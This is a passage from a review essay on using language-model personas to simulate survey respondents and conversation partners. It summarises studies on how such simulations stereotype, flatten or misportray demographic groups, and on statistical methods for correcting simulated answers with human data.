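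Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected the prompts from 47 earlier papers and found that they differed in how they introduced the persona and how they signalled its demographic group. Some told the model "You are a Hispanic woman", some asked it to think of a Hispanic woman, and some used an interview. To signal the group, they used a surname, an ordinary phrase or a labelled field like those on a form. Lutz and colleagues tried all nine combinations on five openly available models, with personas from 15 combinations of race and gender.

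To measure stereotyping, they had the personas describe themselves and counted words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for White or male personas. Black personas kept mentioning resilience, and Asian women were "petite". Surnames and interviews produced the fewest such words in all five models. The format could also change the language of the reply. When the prompt, in English, asked OLMo-2-32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of the self-descriptions came out in another language. With an interview or a surname, none did. (The interview was not a cure for every model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 8% when the prompt said "You are" and 13% in an interview.)

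The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Lutz and colleagues asked personas 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and measured the Wasserstein distance between their answers and the real group's. This distance reflects how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For the most accurate model, it was 0.14 with most formats, 0.12 with interviews that stated the group, and 0.25 for random answers. Interviews that used only a surname also scored 0.14, so in this model surnames reduced stereotyping without making opinions more accurate.

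A likely explanation is that a surname is a weaker signal. Lutz and colleagues treat any difference between groups' self-descriptions as undesirable, and they have no self-descriptions by real people for comparison. A format can therefore do well on their measure just by having less effect. A surname can also have the wrong effect, since surnames common among Black Americans sometimes produced French personas, including a Mr Jeanbaptiste from Paris.

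### Choosing a speaker instead of describing one

The life story in the last row of the table comes from a different procedure, in which the story comes first and the attributes are estimated afterwards. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, asked a language model "Tell me about yourself" until they had about 10,000 answers. In one, a person in their sixties recalls going to school hungry while their mother spent the last of the money on roses. A model then continued each story by answering each demographic question several times, which gave a probability for every attribute.

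Next they matched stories to real survey respondents. The match between respondent $i$, with attributes $t_{i1}, \dots, t_{ik}$, and story $j$ is

$$w_{ij}=\prod_{l=1}^{k}P(d_{jl}=t_{il}),$$

the product of the probabilities that the story's narrator has each of the respondent's attributes. If a story's narrator comes out as over 65 in 80% of answers and as a woman in 50%, its match with a woman of 70 is 0.4. In the version that usually worked better, each respondent got the best-matching story even if someone else already had it. Moon and colleagues added the respondent's attributes to the story and asked the survey questions.

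This is closer to what a statistician means by conditioning, because it selects suitable speakers from a varied collection instead of creating them from a description. However, the model generated the speakers in the collection, and their lives may differ from those of real people in the country with the same attributes.

On a Pew survey about food and biomedical issues, Llama-3-70B's answers were at a distance of 0.227 from the public's when it was given matched stories, 0.238 when it was given attributes as questions and answers, and 0.254 when it was given a short biography that a program assembled from those attributes. Randomly assigned stories did worst, at 0.270. But two random halves of the human respondents were only 0.057 apart, so most of the gap remained. With another model, Mixtral-8x22B, the short biography came closer to the public than the matched stories did on two of three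 surveys. Moon and colleagues mainly used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, because they found the opinions of instruction-trained models too skewed, often towards liberal views. Most simulated partners, including Leslie, run on instruction-trained models.

### What the model fills in

No description is complete. Fang and colleagues gave Leslie an income and a party, but no religion and no place to park. If $m$ stands for the attributes that the text leaves out, the response of the real group is

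$$P(u \mid d,h)=\sum_m P(m \mid d)\,P(u \mid d,m,h).$$

Among real people with attributes $d$, the unstated attributes $m$ occur in the proportions $P(m \mid d)$. A model may write as if those proportions were quite different, and then its simulated response for the group will be wrong even if it portrays each kind of person perfectly.

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira et al., 2026) shows which demographics models choose when the prompt specifies almost nothing about a person. The researchers gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no answers, and asked for a person to fit each one, with an age, gender, race, religion and other attributes. GPT-4o made 99% of its people white and 29% non-binary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 88% of its people women, 35% Asian and practically all agnostic. Llama 3.2 3B produced only straight white men. None of the models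 produced any Muslims or Jews. Average ages were between 28 and 32, and most of the people lived in big American cities and had jobs that require a good education.

The proportions hardly changed when Amidei and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same model, but they differed enormously between models given identical questionnaires. The proportions also changed when the researchers altered the answers to give everyone the highest score for psychoticism, a personality trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. GPT-4o then made 89% of its people non-binary and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 97%, although Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to being non-binary.

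These models are now old, and newer ones will have other defaults. GPT-4o, rather than real people, had filled in the questionnaires while simulating a group with an average age of about 19. A model filling in a form also has to choose a religion, but in a conversation about cars it may never settle on one. Still, the exercise shows that models do not by default fill in missing attributes in the population's proportions, and that the values they fill in can depend on the stated ones in ways that no census supports.

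### Model-written detail and the drift to the left

The natural remedy is to describe each person in more detail. Official statistics cover only a few attributes, so researchers often have a model write the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested how this affects the results. They sampled 1,000 people per US state from Census Bureau data and described them at four levels of detail.

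| Level | Contents | The model's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race, state | None |
| Objective table | Adds education, income, occupation, marital status and so on | Chooses values, mostly from fixed categories |
| Subjective table | Adds party, ideology, religion, personality scores, habits | Chooses values and writes short entries |
| Descriptive | A free-form portrait that starts from the Meta attributes | Writes everything except those attributes |

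Six openly available models wrote about a million personas in total. A model then read one persona at a time and answered a multiple-choice question, with instructions to be faithful to the persona and to avoid "overly politically correct views" that did not fit it.

When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them in a simulation of the 2024 presidential election, the bare Meta personas came closest to the real result. The simulated electorate moved further left with each level of added detail, and at the Descriptive level the Democrats won every state. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the results of those elections were presumably in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues also had models vote as personas that other models had written, and the leftward drift was not limited to any one model. The one exception they found was Yi-34B Chat, which favoured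 the right in a simulation of the 2020 election.

The drift also appeared on 20 questions about everyday choices. As personas gained more model-written detail, they more often preferred a more expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. These questions have no human answers for comparison, so they show the direction of the drift but not which level of detail was most accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore also used 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew questions with the public's real answers. On these, the level of detail affected accuracy much more for some topics than for others. They conclude that no existing method reliably produces realistic opinions for a whole society.

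The tone of the portraits may explain this. As the models wrote more, the portraits became more positive, often using "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioning hardship. The instructions may have contributed, since they asked for "vivid" and "diverse" people at the Descriptive level. In the Subjective table, the model also fills in each persona's party, which may largely decide the election before any persona votes. If so, the error in the formula above is in the proportions of the unstated attributes, and the result would be wrong even if the model cast every persona's vote correctly.

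The experiment is evidence against using details a model has made up, but much weaker evidence against using detail in general. A researcher can instead copy education, income and marital status from a real respondent, as Kaneko and colleagues did. A model-written biography would be a particularly poor choice for a study of electric cars like Fang and colleagues', because it could make the Leslies keener on the product before Jamie says anything.

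Moon and colleagues' life stories were also written by models, yet they often helped. The models had no instruction training, nobody asked them for a vivid character, and the matching step discarded stories that did not fit the respondents. Moon and colleagues also tried asking for stories that fit given demographics, which is closer to the Descriptive personas. With Llama-3-70B, this was the least accurate method on a political survey, but with Mixtral it was the most accurate on two of the three surveys. How a model comes to write a biography apparently matters as much as the biography's length.

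Another argument for detail is that it makes personas more varied. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested this by giving seven models 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot users. The personas were the same 20 people described at four levels of detail, from a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" to a 150-word life history. Yao used a model to extract every opinion from the answers, turned each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between these lists.

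The sentence about an occupation produced most of the gain in variety over using no persona. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not consistently help, and in three of the seven models it made opinions less varied. Education, income, religion and politics then added almost nothing, though the life history restored a little variety. Human judges who compared 42 pairs of answers also tended to find the one-sentence version broader, but the difference was not statistically significant. Adding more personas increased variety more than describing the same ones at greater length. When Yao split 20 personas into four groups, about three-quarters of the kinds of opinion in each group were absent from the others.

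Yao measured variety, and Li, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy. A very diverse set of opinions can still be inaccurate if the wrong ones are in the majority. Together, though, their results remove the two main reasons for having a model embellish a census record.

### How much attributes can predict

Perhaps all these formats perform modestly because a person's attributes only weakly predict what that person will do. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness or irony. The raters' recorded attributes explained at most 10.6% of the variation in ratings in any dataset. The text being rated explained far more, though much of the variation remained unexplained by either. By contrast, attributes explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in 2012,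 but those attributes included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

They then gave attributes to language models and asked them to predict survey answers. The better a simple statistical model could predict an answer from the attributes, the better the language models did, and one of the best captured about 81% of the variation that the statistical model could. Where attributes explained less than a tenth of the variation, the language models' predictions were often worthless. Hu and Collier used GPT-4 and models of similar age or older, so the 81% is out of date. But the 10.6% is a fact about the raters and their recorded attributes, and a better language model cannot extract information that a list of attributes does not contain. (Their statistical model was a simple one that ignored combinations of attributes, so the true ceiling is somewhat higher.)

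*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) compared much newer models with real individuals. It used 1,000 people's answers from five published studies to questions about sharing data with AI systems, such as how often they give a chatbot their name or email address. Nine models predicted each person's answers from demographics, experience with AI, stated attitudes to privacy, or some combination of these. On the usual four- or five-point scales, only an exact match counted as correct.

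Without any information about the person, the models were right about 35% of the time. Demographics improved accuracy less than experience or attitudes did. In the three studies that recorded demographics, combining all three kinds of information raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points to 40.7%. Across all five studies, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 40.4% using experience and attitudes. Larger models and longer reasoning made almost no difference. Stated attitudes were often less useful than experience, probably because people who say they worry about privacy share their data anyway. How people talk to chatbots is not obviously easier to predict than their privacy behavior, though privacy may be an unusually hard case.

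### Averages

A defender of census-based personas can accept all of this and reply that predicting individuals is unnecessary. The population formula uses only the share of each group that responds in a certain way. Similarly, an insurer can estimate quite well how many drivers will crash this year without knowing which ones.

The reply is correct as far as it goes, and predicting individuals can even conflict with portraying a group. Suppose the members of a group choose among four answers in the proportions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A model that always gives the most common answer is right about 40% of individuals, but it portrays a group in which everybody agrees. A model that gives each answer in the right proportion portrays the group perfectly, yet it matches individuals only

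$$0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=30\%$$

of the time. An accuracy of about 40% in *PrivacySim* is therefore compatible with either good or bad group averages.

But averaging removes only errors that vary randomly between personas. An error that all the personas share, like the agreeableness in the hypothetical town, stays in the average no matter how many personas there are. The Democratic sweep in Li, Chen and colleagues' simulation, for example, was an error in averages.

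Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested averages directly in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*. They drew personas from census microdata to match the participants of published studies on security and privacy, and scored the simulated groups out of 100 on 30 results from those studies. The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64. Just over a quarter of the individual scores were 80 or higher, so accurate averages are possible, but larger and newer models were not reliably better. The scores for behaviour depend on whether an effect goes in the right direction and how large it is, but not on how its size compares with the human one. As a result, a simulation that exactly reproduced a behaviour 1.4 times as common in one condition as in the other would score only about 54.

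Li, Li and colleagues also compared four formats: a plain list, a model-written biography, a biography that covered the person's general attitude to privacy, and one tailored to the topic of the test. The formats' overall averages were within a point of each other, but they failed on different tests. In one experiment, real users disclosed more on a website that linked to its privacy policy. Personas with a general attitude to privacy gave false information almost every time, with or without the link. Tailored personas all gave false information without the link, but only 21 of 100 did so with it. The general-attitude format did better on a survey question about shredding or burning personal documents. Those personas spread their answers over most of the five-point scale, and some explained that they had no shredder, while 754 of the 759 tailored personas gave the highest answer.

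## Whether simulated groups hold the opinions of real groups

A simulation can match a population in one respect and differ greatly from it in another. In a hypothetical town with equal numbers of homeowners and renters, 60% of the homeowners and 40% of the renters would consider an electric car. If a model plays every resident and always gives the majority answer of that resident's group, all of the simulated homeowners would consider one and none of the simulated renters would. The simulation matches the town's overall figure of 50%, but it widens the gap between the two groups from 20 percentage points to 100.

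| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Whole town that would consider one | 50% | 50% |
| Homeowners that would | 60% | 100% |
| Renters that would | 40% | 0% |
| Variance within each group | 0.24 | 0 |
| Correlation between owning a home and saying yes | 0.2 | 1 |

The simulated population's average is exactly right, but each group's average is off by 40 points, so subgroup fidelity, the closeness of simulated members of a group to real ones, is poor. There is also no variation within each simulated group, which is an extreme case of flattening. A chatbot tested on this simulated town would never encounter a homeowner who wants to keep a petrol car, although 40% of the real homeowners do.

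A simulation can match how often a group gives each answer but get the relations between answers wrong. Suppose 60% of homeowners would consider an electric car and 60% have somewhere to charge one. These could be the same people, or as few as 20% of homeowners could be in both groups. A simulation with both percentages right could still contain far too many people who would consider an electric car but have nowhere to charge it. These relations matter more in a conversation than in a one-question poll because a conversation touches on many opinions.

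### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, a method they called silicon sampling. Because the people whose writing trains a model are not a cross-section of the country, they took the backgrounds of real respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and wrote a first-person backstory for each. OpenAI's GPT-3 then answered as that person.

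How well this works depends on what they named the model's algorithmic fidelity, meaning how accurately the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in various human groups. They set four criteria:

- Readers cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
- Readers can infer key parts of the backstory from the response.
- The response follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
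- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

None of these explicitly requires members of a group to disagree with one another as much as real members do.

GPT-3 predicted average vote shares well. Its simulated respondents had an average probability of 39.1% of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, and 40.4% of the ANES respondents reported doing so. For Donald Trump, the figures were 43.2% and 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020. The simulated vote matched the real respondent's vote in 85% to 89% of cases. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans but only 53% to 62% among independents.

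This test was easier than it looks because the backstories included party and ideology, which largely determine how a partisan votes. Argyle and colleagues also calculated agreement by counting a Republican vote whenever the model gave one a probability above 50%. This treats everyone with the same backstory as voting the same way, so the agreement figures don't measure whether the model reproduced disagreement among similar people.

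"Out of One, Many" tested whether GPT-3 could reproduce the relations between people's answers by giving it a respondent's answers to eleven questions and having it predict the twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations between the given and predicted answers differed from the human associations by only 0.026 on average, although errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average. The paper concluded that researchers studying American politics could use silicon samples, which are sets of simulated respondents, to explore hypotheses before paying for human samples. One of its three studies cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

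### What the averages concealed

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, also used ANES respondents but asked questions that leave more room for disagreement. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo played each of 7,530 respondents 30 times and rated 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and women, from 0 (cold feelings) to 100 (warm feelings). The prompt gave each persona's demographics, party, ideology and interest in politics.

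The averages again looked good. Each was within one standard deviation of the human average, though that is a generous margin of about 20 points. The ratings by party were worse. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The errors were 10 to 20 points and partly canceled out when Bisbee and colleagues averaged over the parties, as in the town of homeowners and renters.

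The simulated ratings also varied too little, which is a problem for the pilot studies that Argyle and colleagues had recommended. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one has grown since 2012. To have a 99% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ when the gap has standard deviation $\sigma$, the study needs about

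$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96+2.33)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people. In the human data $\sigma$ is 31.4 and $\delta$ is 7.8, so the study needs about 300. ChatGPT's answers gave a smaller spread (16.1) and a larger change (12.5), from which Bisbee and colleagues calculated that 33 people would be enough. With 33 real people, the chance of detecting the change would be roughly 30%.

Flattening misleads researchers in the same way when they count conversations. If the 17 or so Leslies from a minority group all take the same position on electric cars, the usual formula for the margin of error gives zero, no matter how divided the real group is.

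ChatGPT was least accurate at reproducing the relations between people's attributes and their feelings. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how each attribute, such as age or education, was associated with each rating, holding the other attributes constant. In 48% of cases the simulated association differed significantly from the human one, and in about a third of those (about 15% of all cases) it had the opposite sign.

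The results were also hard to reproduce. The same prompt gave a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April because OpenAI had updated the model in between. A researcher can avoid such changes by keeping a copy of an openly available model, but small changes to the prompt also altered the results.

### Groups as outsiders see them

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) suspected that much of a model's portrayal of a group comes from people outside it. Online text seldom identifies its author, and text that names a group is at least as likely to be written by an outsider as by a member. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore repeat what sighted people write about blindness, a problem Wang and colleagues call misportrayal.

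Testing whether a model answers like members of a group or like outsiders imitating them requires answers from both. Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then instructed four models to speak from the perspective of each identity, such as a Black woman living in America, and collected 100 answers to each question for each identity. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, as they stood in July and August 2023.

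Wang and colleagues used six measures of similarity, based on wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale. With four models, that makes 24 comparisons for each identity and question. The table shows how often the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote.

| Persona | What it is like to be one | Two political questions |
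|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

On the political questions, the simulated answers for members of Generation Z (27 of 48) and women (26 of 48) were also more like imitations. Most other identities did not show this pattern consistently. Misportrayal also did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rewrite a sentence more positively, because identity hardly affected those answers.

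In one such imitation, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision by writing that it could not fully see the crowds at the border or the faces of people trying to enter. The problem is not confined to minorities, since it also appeared with White personas. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely comment on their own race, so descriptions of Whiteness come disproportionately from other people.

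The measure is relative, so an answer can be closer to the outsiders' version than to the group's own and still be far from both. But it does identify an error that more census detail would not fix, since outsiders' descriptions come with every added label. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, but did not make them match. Names helped less with White personas, and no name can indicate impaired vision. Fang and colleagues called every simulated member of the public Leslie, so their names carried no information about ethnicity.

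### Too little disagreement within groups

Wang and colleagues also compared how much answers varied within each group. On nearly every measure, for every model and identity, the simulated answers varied less than the human ones. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five points on the scale. People placed their own answers on the scale, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers, which may explain part of that gap but not why the wording and meaning also varied less. Simulated non-binary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they". One real participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions about who counts as non-binary.

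Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the way models learn, because training rewards the more likely text, and they expect newer models trained in this way to have the same problem. The mathematics does not quite support that explanation. During training, the penalty for each piece of text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If 60% of a group's texts say yes and the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, the average penalty is

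$$-0.6\ln q-0.4\ln(1-q).$$

The expected loss is lowest, at 0.67, when $q$, the probability the model gives to the majority answer, is 0.6. It rises to 1.85 when $q$ is 0.99. Training of this kind therefore favours keeping the 60–40 split over always giving the majority answer. A more plausible cause of flattening is the later training to follow instructions, which all four models had undergone. Wang and colleagues suspect this cause for the GPT models. If that is right, flattening is avoidable, although it may be common in the language models that people actually use.

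Making GPT-4's word choices more random did not make its answers as varied in meaning as people's, even at a temperature of 1.4. At that setting, it began to write gibberish, and its answers contained more unusual words than people's did.

Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, found that simulated answers varied too little within groups and too much between them. In their study, 126 people answered six questions about such things as their values, skills and average day, producing 756 texts. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions while playing each of these people. Each model was given four levels of detail about each person, from race alone to a full profile with occupation and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 personas.

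The personas wrote about "heritage" and "resilience", and the Hispanic ones kept mentioning their "abuela" (grandmother). Human participants of every race wrote mostly about work, family and how they spend their time. The personas' texts were also more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, average sentiment was 0.81 for Hispanic personas and 0.48 for Hispanic participants. The prompts partly explain the emphasis on race, since they specified each persona's race, while the survey did not ask people to write about theirs. But census-based personas share this feature, because their prompts also list attributes that a person might never bring up.

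To measure variety, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculated the average difference in meaning between texts from the same group. These are the results when the prompt gave only race:

| Group | Personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| Black | 1.39 | 1.88 |
| Hispanic | 1.19 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 1.11 | 1.86 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.10 | 1.91 |

All the Asian personas played by one model had the same prompt, so we would expect them to lose some variety, but the White personas also shared a prompt and lost much less. Real people varied about equally in every group. With full profiles, the overall score for personas rose to 1.71, below the human score of 1.91, and the differences between racial groups remained about three times as large as among people. The scores are probably doubled, since the formula in the paper cannot produce values much above 1, but this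 does not affect the comparison.

### Newer models and better questions

Most of these experiments used models that are several generations old. There is less evidence on recent models, but it does not suggest the problem has gone away. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a fast and a slow method of producing silicon samples with GPT 5.4. The fast method was at least as accurate but had largely the same weaknesses, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

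In *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) asked seven models and real people from Bangladesh about the country's politics, religion and gender roles. Local annotators judged that about 87% of the human answers fully addressed the question, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model. These ratings measure the quality of explanations rather than the distribution of opinions. The models' answers were also more positive than the human ones and contained fewer words such as "violence" and "corruption".

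In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff put outside researchers' questions to 2,000 American adults and a matched simulated sample. They report that the simulation failed to reproduce human response patterns on both political and nonpolitical topics. The report's publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in that conclusion.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method by Maier and colleagues that gave more encouraging results by having the model write its reaction in words instead of choosing a number on a scale. A program then compares the meaning of this text with a reference statement for each point on the scale, and uses the similarities to spread the response over the points. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses, the simulated product rankings matched the human rankings about 90% as closely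 as people's own rankings match when they are asked twice. The spread of answers was also realistic. PyMC Labs developed the method with Colgate-Palmolive. The reported figures are for whole survey samples rather than demographic groups, but they suggest that some of the flattening in earlier surveys came from making models pick a number, which a simulated conversation partner does not have to do.

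*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persona helps a model simulate survey respondents, using data from Americans who took part in the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Two small models answered 31 questions for each respondent, once with no information about the respondent and once as a persona with up to eight of the respondent's attributes, including age, income, religion and ethnicity.

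| | Exact matches without persona | Exact matches with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the answers. Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant. Without a persona, the prompt was the same for every respondent, so the model could do little more than give everyone a popular answer. Adding a persona with eight facts about the respondent did not improve on that.

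Accuracy changed more for some questions and groups than it did overall. Personas made both models more accurate about confidence in the United Nations. They raised Llama's accuracy for people on low incomes from 34.7% to 36.6%, but lowered it from 39.2% to 30.6% for people who had never had a job. Taday Morocho and colleagues found the largest changes in small groups, where chance also affects results most, and they ran each prompt only once.

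However, they counted matches with individuals, and a persona can make a group's average more accurate without matching more individuals. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages in the European Social Survey from −0.03 to 0.52. A label can evidently help a model rank countries even if it provides little information about which people in a country hold which view. But a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between groups. In the town of homeowners and renters, for example, the simulated group averages correlate perfectly with the real ones.

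### Selecting personas by their answers

If personas with the right demographics give the wrong answers, a researcher can select personas by their answers instead. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) began with posts on blogs, Reddit and Twitter. A model summarised each author as a short persona, and more than 160,000 personas passed quality checks. A model then played each persona and filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits that a million people from 223 countries and regions had also completed.

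The selection has two stages. For a persona whose answers are $x_i$, the first stage calculates

$$w_i=\frac{r_{\text{human}}(x_i)}{r_{\text{persona}}(x_i)},$$

where $r$ is how common such answers are among people or among personas. If 3% of people answer like a shy, anxious person but only 1% of personas do, those personas have a ratio of 3. Hu and colleagues discard the 30% of personas with the lowest ratios, which are the types that the collection has too many of. The second stage uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. It works out how far each persona's answers would have to move for the whole set to coincide with the human answers. The final 5,000 are a random draw in which personas that would have to move far have a low chance of selection.

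On the personality questionnaire, this selection reduced the average distance from the human distribution by 29% compared with the unselected personas. That result is partly circular, because the same questionnaire guided the selection. On three other psychological questionnaires, the reduction was only about 5%. The selected personas beat the best rival collection on those three by 33%, but most of that advantage existed before selection, so it came from the underlying collection of personas based on real people's posts.

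Hu and colleagues also checked how traits correlate with each other. In their selected personas, the correlations differed from the human ones by 0.37 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. For NVIDIA's Nemotron personas, which come from census data, the difference was 0.87. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Nemotron personas are American and the human answers come from all over the world, but it clearly shows that personas with well-founded demographics can still have unrealistic psychology.

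Adapting the personas to a particular group meant searching the collection for similar personas and having a model revise them. This cut one measure of distance by about a third for American teenagers but by only 2% for East Asia.

The method needs many answers from people in the population of interest to questions related to the topic. A million personality tests can inform a study of personality, but not one of what Americans think of electric cars. Selecting personas by their answers can also upset the mix of ages and incomes that a census-based sample was designed to match, unless the researcher controls for both. And because the answers depend on which model simulates the personas, a selection made with one model may not work with another.

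In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) also based personas on real posts, from the social network Bluesky, and matched them to survey respondents as Moon and colleagues had. Only 18% of their life stories contradicted themselves, compared with 63% of Moon and colleagues' stories. Yet on a Pew survey, the distance between the simulated answers and the public's was 0.35, no better than with the older stories to two decimal places, while the human benchmark was 0.06. Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who lean one way on one question lean the same way on related questions, was 0.78 for people and 0.39 for the personas. Someone who learned such a persona's view on one issue in conversation could therefore still have little idea of its view on a related one.

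### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Another way to respond to these findings is to accept that simulated answers are wrong and use a sample of people to measure by how much. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method for estimating how a population would rate a chatbot's responses, for example as helpful or harmful. It is meant for the common situation where a researcher has some human ratings, but from a mix of people that doesn't match the population.

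In a hypothetical city, half the adults are under 50. A chatbot would seem helpful to 60% of the younger adults and 30% of the older ones, so the true overall rate is 45%. A researcher has ratings from 100 people, but 80 of them are under 50. The researcher also has a statistical model, trained partly on persona ratings, that wrongly predicts 80% for everybody.

The method starts from the prediction of 80% and corrects it using its errors for the people in the sample. The prediction was 20 points too high for the younger people and 50 points too high for the older ones. Each younger person gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older person 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so that both age groups count equally. The weighted average error is 35 points, and subtracting it from 80% gives the correct figure of 45%.

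In general, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\hat\mu_i+\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s}\hat\alpha_j\,(Y_j-\hat\mu_j).$$

The first term averages the predictions $\hat\mu_i$ over $N_t$ members of the target population, whose ratings nobody has collected. The second term compares the rating $Y_j$ from each of the $N_s$ people in the human sample with the prediction for that person, and applies the weight $\hat\alpha_j$. The weights also allow for people who drop out without giving a rating.

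"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is sound if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. In the example, the weights were right, so they corrected for the bad predictions. If the predictions had been right (60% and 30%), bad weights would have done no harm because there would have been no average error to correct. The method fails if both are bad. For example, with predictions of 80% and equal weights for everyone, it gives 54%.

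Guerdan and colleagues tested a new method for combining human and simulated ratings. They used 300 conversations that people had rated for harmfulness, and census figures to define the mix of people in the target population. They then checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average. Intervals based on persona ratings alone never did. Intervals from an earlier method, which does not allow for a skewed sample, contained it 40% of the time, and intervals from the new method 86% of the time. In most of these tests, the "persona ratings" were human ratings with errors added on purpose. Ratings from actual models correlated only weakly with human ratings (0.43 for GPT-5), but the new method still did much better than the earlier one.

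A census and imperfect personas can therefore contribute to a sound estimate if the researcher also has human ratings and each rater's characteristics. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same ratings on average in the sample and in the population. It also needs raters of every relevant kind. All 56 of Fang and colleagues' human participants had a driving licence, so no weighting could make them represent people who do not drive. The method corrects a statistic, such as the share of people who found Jamie persuasive, but does not change the simulated conversations behind it.

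## Whether simulated people converse as real people do

Simulated conversations can be unrealistic even if every opinion in them is right. A survey sets the questions, the possible answers and the length, so a respondent only has to choose answers. In a conversation, people also decide how much to write, whether to object and when to leave. Suppose two simulated people would both tick "unlikely to buy an electric car" in a survey. In a conversation with a chatbot, one types "cant afford it". The other thanks the chatbot for its helpful overview, mentions the upfront cost and asks about tax credits. Their survey answers are identical, but the second person gives a chatbot that is trying to persuade them much more information to use in its arguments.

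It also matters when people stop replying. If one person in ten gave up after each message, only 31% would send a twelfth ($0.9^{11}$), and most people would never see an argument that the chatbot made only at the end. Fang and colleagues could not observe when people would stop, because all their conversations ran for twelve turns, whether the partner was Leslie or a person.

### Jamie with Leslie and with people

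The study compared 25 of Jamie's conversations with Leslie, the simulated partner, with 25 of Jamie's conversations with people. A program calculated how similar in meaning each of Jamie's messages was to Jamie's previous one. The average similarity was 0.57 with Leslie and 0.48 with people, so Jamie repeated itself more with the simulated partner. Across all the simulated conversations, the similarity rose from 0.53 in the early turns to 0.66 in the last ones, while with people it stayed fairly stable. Perhaps people kept bringing up something new, whereas two copies of GPT-4 settled into agreement.

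This is indirect evidence about Leslie, since the messages are Jamie's. It also depends on the settings, as changing Jamie's temperature alone moved the average in the simulation between 0.48 and 0.64. Fang and colleagues describe the two sets of 25 as having the same set-ups, but they had assigned the settings at random, so only about five of the 131 simulated conversations should have combined electric cars, persuasion and the temperature used with people. Unless they ran extra conversations, the match cannot have been exact.

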